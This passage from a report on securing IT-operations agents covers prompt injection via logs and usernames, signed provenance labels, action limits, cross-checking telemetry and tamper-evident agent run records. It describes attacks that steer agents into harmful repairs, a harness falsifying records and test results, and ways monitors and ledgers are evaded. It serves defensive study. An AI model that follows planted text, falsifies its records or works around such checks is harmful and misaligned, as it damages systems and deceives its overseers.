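Anyone who can edit the stored logs could change a label from "visitor" to "program". *MemLineage* (2026) raises this problem for agents with long-term memory. It points out that NeuroTaint, a system that tracks the influence of untrusted text across sessions, does not protect its labels cryptographically, so an attacker who can write to the memory can change them.

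A signature solves this if it covers the labels as well as the values. The shop's login service could sign this record:

```
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T09:14:07Z",
  "service": "web-login",
  "event": "login_failed",
  "reason": "no_such_user",
  "username": {"ref": "text-8841", "length": 25, "hash": "6b1f..."},
  "supplied_by": {
    "time": "program", "service": "program", "event": "program",
    "reason": "program", "username": "visitor"
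  },
  "sequence": 48213,
  "signature": "a93e..."
}
```

The login service stores the visitor's words separately and puts only a reference to them, their length and a hash in the record. As with redacted fields, the hash should also cover a random value. If an intruder changes "visitor" to "program", or substitutes other text for the username, the check fails.

The telemetry system by He and Yu keeps free text apart from its signed records in much the same way, and verifies the text against its hash before delivering it. Signatures on batches of 256 records, together with regular checkpoints, add less than one byte per record. Each record also contains the hash of a schema that describes the permitted fields. Because the username always comes from a visitor, for example, a programmer could put its origin label in the schema instead of repeating it in every record.

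The application is the best place to assign the labels because it reads the value directly from the login form. A collector that receives finished text has to infer which part came from the form, as AIOpsShield does with its templates.

But the signature only proves that the login service assigned these labels, and they may be wrong. If the "reason" field were labeled "program" but contained an error message quoting the visitor's input, the visitor's words would reach the agent with a valid signature and a trusted label. The field should contain a code from a fixed list, such as "no_such_user", and the software should reject any other value.

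Signatures can also justify giving an agent more freedom. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that, because agents sometimes have good reason to follow outside documentation, a signature from an authenticated maintainer could justify a less restrictive label. A runbook signed by the organization's own engineers might qualify, but a remedy quoted in a log entry would not, even if the entry had a valid signature.

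### Limits on what the agent can do

Labels protect a system only when they affect what an agent is allowed to do. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* advises designers to assume that anything an agent can do for its user could also result from a model mistake or a prompt injection. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that manage networks and IT systems, similarly states that tickets, runbooks and chat transcripts should never directly authorize privileged actions.

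A policy for the shop might look like this:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read metrics or check a service's health | Always allowed |
| Restart a service | Allowed if the agent has read only program-supplied fields, and at most once an hour |
| Install or downgrade software | Allowed only for versions on the engineers' list, with approval |
| Add a software source, change domain settings or widen permissions | Not available to the agent |

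The simplest protection is to give an investigating agent read-only tools. With these, the agent in the GhostJacking attack could only have recommended a change to the domain settings. A read-only agent can still mislead whoever acts on its findings. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, the model had no tools at all, yet planted text led it to recommend no response to real attacks. If a second agent carries out the repairs, the first agent's report should keep the labels on its evidence. Under He and Yu's stricter rule, summaries and suspected causes may guide an investigation but cannot authorize an automatic repair.

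Command checks can block a harmful fix even when the agent believes a false explanation of the fault. A program that compares each proposed command with a list of approved sources, versions and settings would block all three harmful fixes from the AIOpsDoom tests. It can also check where each part of a command came from. For example, an agent may decide that the web server needs an upgrade, but the download address should come from the company's configuration and never from a log.

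Such lists are hard to complete. Progent enforces such rules on tool calls, but Choi and colleagues' attacks still succeeded against it 22.2% of the time because its policies did not restrict every value the attacker could corrupt. Complete lists may be easier to write for operations than for general office work, since a company usually knows which software sources it uses. But an agent restricted to approved repairs cannot fix a fault that nobody anticipated, so companies will have to leave more of these faults to engineers.

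Human approval covers some of the remaining cases, but Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests tire people out and give attackers someone to deceive. An automated reviewer may not help the person much. Choi and colleagues tested Meta's AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to judge whether an agent's actions match its user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and sent 14 to a person, but it identified the false data as the reason in only one of those.

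Labels can make approval requests more informative. When Microsoft's framework blocks a tool call, it can ask a person to decide and show them which label caused the block. For the shop, a useful request would be "Reset the login database? The only evidence of corruption is text typed by a visitor." An administrator could refuse that in a few seconds. The software should write the sentence about the evidence instead of the model, because a misled model would probably describe the visitor's claim as a finding.

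These rules don't prevent an agent from making a mistaken repair based entirely on trusted fields. An attacker can attempt 100 logins with random usernames, and the program will correctly record 100 errors. The agent never sees the attacker's words, but it may conclude from the errors that the login service is broken and restart it.

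## How can a reported fault be checked against the system itself?

An agent can test an error report by repeating the operation that reportedly failed, querying the component that supposedly broke, comparing the logs with other telemetry, and looking for a recent change that would explain the fault. These checks can show that a reported fault never happened, but they help less when an attacker causes real errors and supplies a false explanation. The agent then has to check the claimed cause and the proposed fix separately.

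### Four checks and what would defeat them

Suppose customers complain that they cannot log in to the shop, and the agent finds "login database is corrupt" in the log. The agent could first try to reproduce the fault by logging in with a test account. If the login succeeds, the database can at least look up one user. To defeat this check, an attacker would have to make the test login fail too, for example by flooding the login page with requests.

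Repeating the logged request exactly is riskier. If the report is forged, the attacker chose that request and could have picked one that always fails, such as a login with an invented username. Repeating the request can also do damage, such as charging a card twice, so the agent should do it on a test copy of the system. Many genuine faults come and go, so one successful attempt does not rule out a fault.

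The agent could also query the database directly, since many databases have a command that looks for corrupted data. An attacker would need control of the database, or of the tool that runs the command, to falsify the answer. A tool can also mislead the agent without an attacker. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns et al., 2026) gives the example of a tool that pings a server at a stored address. After a network change, that address may belong to another machine, whose reply leads the agent to conclude that the server is healthy.

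Next, the agent could compare the log with metrics and traces. A corrupt database should cause a rise in failed queries, and the traces of failed logins should end in an error at the database. Someone cannot produce those signals just by typing a sentence into the username box, but they can raise the error counts in logs, metrics and traces together by sending thousands of bad requests.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* proposes automating this comparison. Software would measure how far the three kinds of telemetry disagree and, above a set limit, request more evidence or restrict what the agent can do. The survey warns that related sensors "may agree and still be wrong". Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because different failures can produce the same metrics and most companies keep traces for only a sample of requests.

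Finally, the agent could check whether the system changed recently. If the errors began minutes after engineers deployed a new login service, the deployment is a plausible cause. An attacker would need access to the company's code or deployment system to forge a deployment record. But many companies announce their releases, so an attacker could instead wait for a real one and start sending bad requests just afterwards. A fault can also occur without a recent change, since disks fill up and certificates expire on their own.

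In all these checks, the agent should be careful about treating missing evidence of a fault as a sign that the system is healthy. As He and Yu point out, an absence of errors can also mean that nobody was monitoring the part that failed.

### When are two sources independent?

Comparing sources helps only if an attacker cannot make them agree. A power grid's control center, for example, estimates the state of the whole grid from many meters. Their readings overlap, so a faulty one usually conflicts with the others. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that an attacker who controls the right meters can falsify readings without creating a conflict.

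In their simplified model, the readings z depend on the state x through a known matrix H, plus small measurement errors e. The control center finds the best-fitting estimate x̂ and raises an alarm if the remaining mismatch exceeds a threshold τ:

```
z = Hx + e
alarm if  ‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ
```

An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by some amount c adds Hc to the readings. The best-fitting estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the mismatch stays the same:

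```
(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)  =  z − Hx̂
```

Suppose two lines leaving a substation carry 30 and 20 megawatts, and a third meter shows the total of 50. If an attacker changes the first reading to 40, the numbers no longer add up unless the attacker also changes the total to 60. Protecting only the total would not help, because the attacker could report 40 and 10 for the two lines. But if the company protects both the total and the second line's reading, any significant false reading for the first line causes a conflict.

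*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* showed that, in general, protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient to detect such attacks. A set of basic measurements comes from enough meters to determine the state of the grid on their own.

In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that controlling 10 meters was usually enough to set one chosen variable to a false value. The attack is still difficult because the attacker must know the grid's current layout and tamper with meters that are often in guarded places, and experienced operators might notice something odd. The simplified model is also less accurate for large grids.

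An attacker can fake a fault more easily on a website such as an online shop, because every request can affect the site's logs, metrics and traces. A stranger who sends 100 bad requests changes all three consistently without breaking into anything. The agent therefore needs evidence that does not depend on visitors' requests, such as the database's own corruption check or the deployment record.

Whether two sources are independent also depends on what might be wrong. Abuzakuk and colleagues suggest checking a log-reading tool by connecting to the server and opening the log file directly. This is a good way to detect a broken tool, but both methods return the same username, so they are not independent checks on text that a stranger typed as the username.

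### Hearsay and the second writer

A company can also create an independent source by adding a second writer, like the mail gateway in Zhao's example. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* on the records that software keeps of AI agents' runs. They did not study the telemetry that agents read, so their results apply to forged error messages only by analogy.

The software that runs an agent's tools, which Dai and colleagues call the harness, usually writes the only record of what the agent did. They examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They then added a hash chain to the record of one harness, aider, and made aider falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs because nobody changed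 the false records after aider wrote them.

Human and model readers were also unreliable at detecting altered records. Dai and colleagues removed, changed or added one item in each of 115 records, then asked the readers whether each record had been altered. Readers saw each record without the other version for comparison.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Original records called altered |
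|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five genuine records. The alterations were subtle because Dai and colleagues revised their method until a model that saw both versions side by side could not pick out the altered one. Readers would probably catch clumsier changes more often. The same three models correctly named the fault the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs, so a reader can understand a record well without noticing that somebody changed it.

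For the second writer, Dai and colleagues used a separate program that kept a ledger outside the harness. It logged every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Simple software then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Events found only in the ledger had been left out of the record, and entries found only in the record had been invented or changed.

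In the cleanest test, all the comparison rules were fixed before the runs. The software reported 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also reported gaps in 15 of the unaltered records, but these were real gaps, because SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had failed to record some of the model's tool calls.

The software flagged 109 of another 115 altered records, which were in five formats. The false-alarm rate is less clear in this test because Dai and colleagues wrote some of the exceptions to their rules after seeing the records. The software wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 originals when it used only the exceptions they had named in advance, and one when it used all of them.

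They also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add false items that the software would miss. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence succeeded, because the software checked only that the sentence was somewhere in the ledger. A stricter version, which let each ledger entry match only one item, caught all 50 attempts in a second round.

In the hardest case, the harness gave false results to both the model and the record. In 14 runs, an added program changed any failing test output to a pass before the model or the record received it. The messages in the ledger therefore contained the false result too, and they misled a model that read them. But the ledger also held the test's exit code, a number a program returns to indicate success or failure. Checking the exit code detected the false result in all 11 runs with a failing result to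 change, and it raised no false alarms in 14 control runs.

The ledger can miss a change to the text of a run's last tool output, because the harness never sends that output back to the model and the ledger holds only its exit code. Whoever operates the ledger could also rewrite it. Dai and colleagues checked for this in the runs with the fixed rules by retrieving the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls, which matched the ledger exactly. Not every provider keeps such copies. The experiments covered only five harnesses and 14 tasks, none longer than seven minutes.

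For the shop, the second writer could be the load balancer, the machine that passes visitors' requests to the login service. If an intruder made the login service record 50 failures that never happened, the load balancer would have no record of matching requests. But if a stranger typed a false diagnosis into the login page, the load balancer would have a record of that request, even though the diagnosis was false. The false result in the harness experiment also shows that a message can be recorded accurately and still be untrue. A second writer is therefore most useful when it records results, such as an exit code or the outcome of a database check.

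### Real errors with a false explanation

An attacker who sends real requests does not have to falsify any record of them. In the attack by Pasquini and colleagues described earlier, the attacker requested nonexistent pages, causing a burst of "page not found" errors, and planted text in which the attacker blamed the errors on the web server's outdated version.

The agent consulted metrics, logs and traces, which correctly showed that requests were failing. But it never tested whether the server's version could cause the errors.

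*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* offers a sensible rule for such cases. Text from outsiders may suggest a hypothesis, but it must not lead to a change without independent checks. Here the planted text and the agent's diagnosis involve three claims, each of which needs its own check:

| Claim | Check | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Many requests end in "page not found" | Count the errors and repeat some of the requests | The claim is true |
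| The server's version causes the errors | Request a page that exists, then send the failed requests to a test copy with a newer version from a trusted source | The existing page loads, and the missing pages are missing in both versions |
| An upgrade from the suggested source is a suitable fix | Compare the source with the company's approved list before installing anything | The source is not on the list |

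The second claim is also technically implausible. A browser and a server agree on encryption before the browser requests a page. If the encryption failed, the server would not receive the request and could not reply that the page was missing. Another clue is that many of the requested addresses were random strings that no page on the site would link to.

The agent should check the software source before trying the upgrade, even on a test copy, because installing a malicious package can run the attacker's code.

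The first check cannot distinguish a true explanation from a false one, because the errors are real in both cases. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) makes the same argument as the earlier one about two identical signed records, but includes the results of any checks in what the agent observes. A useful check would give a different result if the explanation were false.

It is also a mistake to apply the fix and wait to see whether the errors stop. The attacker is causing the errors and can stop sending requests once the agent has installed the upgrade, which makes the false diagnosis appear correct. Resending the original failing requests is a better test, because the attacker cannot change how the server answers them unless the upgrade has given the attacker control of the server.

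A repair can succeed after a wrong diagnosis even when nobody is attacking. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested operations agents on live systems with simulated faults. Between 22% and 62% of runs with a wrong initial diagnosis still ended in a successful repair, depending on the agent and conditions. Some agents recognized a familiar symptom and, without understanding the cause, applied a remedy that worked. Others kept trying when they noticed that the fault persisted.

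In a still harder case, the attacker's explanation is correct. Suppose the shop limits how many times each person can try to log in per minute. An attacker exceeds the limit thousands of times, which causes real "too many requests" errors, and plants a message that blames the limit. Removing the limit would stop the errors, but it would also let the attacker guess passwords as fast as the server can answer. The agent could identify the cause correctly and still make a harmful repair, so it also has to check what else the fix would change. Fixed limits on an agent's actions are most useful in cases like this.

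### How well agents cross-check, and what it costs

Clark and colleagues' tests suggest that agents gather plenty of evidence but settle on an explanation too early. They gave agents 90 problems, three times each, with and without "noise" (small, temporary disturbances unrelated to the main fault). The times below are averages that count a timed-out run as 1,800 seconds.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, no noise | Correct diagnosis, with noise | Time to diagnosis, no noise | Time to diagnosis, with noise |
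|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 292.5 s | 314.0 s |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 176.4 s | 218.1 s |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 114.0 s | 170.5 s |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 674.5 s | 656.4 s |

Noise lowered the accuracy of every agent. Clark and colleagues found that the agents always treated the first plausible anomaly as the fault. In several cases an agent found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it did not fit the disturbance the agent was pursuing. The agents ran about 19 to 28 commands to inspect the system before their first repair, so insufficient inspection alone does not explain their mistakes.

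*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) found a similar habit in an agent from the OpenRCA benchmark. The agent starts with metrics and checks its findings against logs and traces, but it often skips some of the available files and tends to choose the first anomaly it detects. Neither test involved an attacker, but an attacker could exploit this habit by planting a plausible explanation for the agent to find early in the investigation.

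Abuzakuk and colleagues tried to prevent early conclusions with a fixed rule. In their system, RIVA, one agent chooses which properties of a system to verify, and a second devises and runs the tests. The first agent may reach a conclusion about a property only after a set number of different tools have been used to check it. In some trials, the researchers made the tool for reading logs or the tool for reading metrics return nothing, without any error message. The table shows the average success rates with the model gpt-oss-120b.

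| System | All tools working | Log tool broken | Metrics tool broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one tool per property | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two tools per property | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three tools per property | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a broken tool, RIVA succeeded 50.0% of the time on average, compared with 27.3% for the ordinary agent. Abuzakuk and colleagues describe this as recovering from broken tools. But the ordinary agent succeeded only 28.0% of the time when every tool worked, so the broken tools barely affected it, and the results are better evidence that a second check helps in general. Abuzakuk and colleagues credit most of the improvement when all tools work to the division of labor between RIVA's two agents, but RIVA does no better than the ordinary agent when it has the same division and only one tool per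 property.

The second check did not make investigations longer. With working tools, RIVA took at most 17 steps when it used two tools per property, whereas a third of the ordinary agent's runs reached the 45-step limit. RIVA's peak token use was also about half the ordinary agent's, at 38,000 compared with 78,000.

Requiring a third tool made RIVA useless, because the test environment did not offer three different ways to check the same property. The system kept looking for another tool until it ran out of steps. An operations agent under such a rule would miss every fault that it could not check in enough different ways. Abuzakuk and colleagues suggest letting the agent continue with lower confidence. For a risky repair, passing the incomplete evidence to an engineer would be safer.

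These trials simulated missing data, not false data. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of whether cross-checking protects operations agents from planted explanations, or of how many genuine faults it would make them miss.

During an outage, an agent must also decide which checks are worth the time. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) argues that a check is worth making only if its result could change what the agent does next. On ToolSandbox, a benchmark for agents that use tools, a policy based on this idea reduced the cost of checking by 33.9% compared with a fixed policy, and the agent was just as reliable at going ahead when it was safe. In the shop, a quick check may be enough before the agent restarts a stalled service, since an unnecessary restart does little harm. Before it replaces the web server's software, it should at least request a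 page that exists, because one successful reply would rule out the reason for the upgrade.
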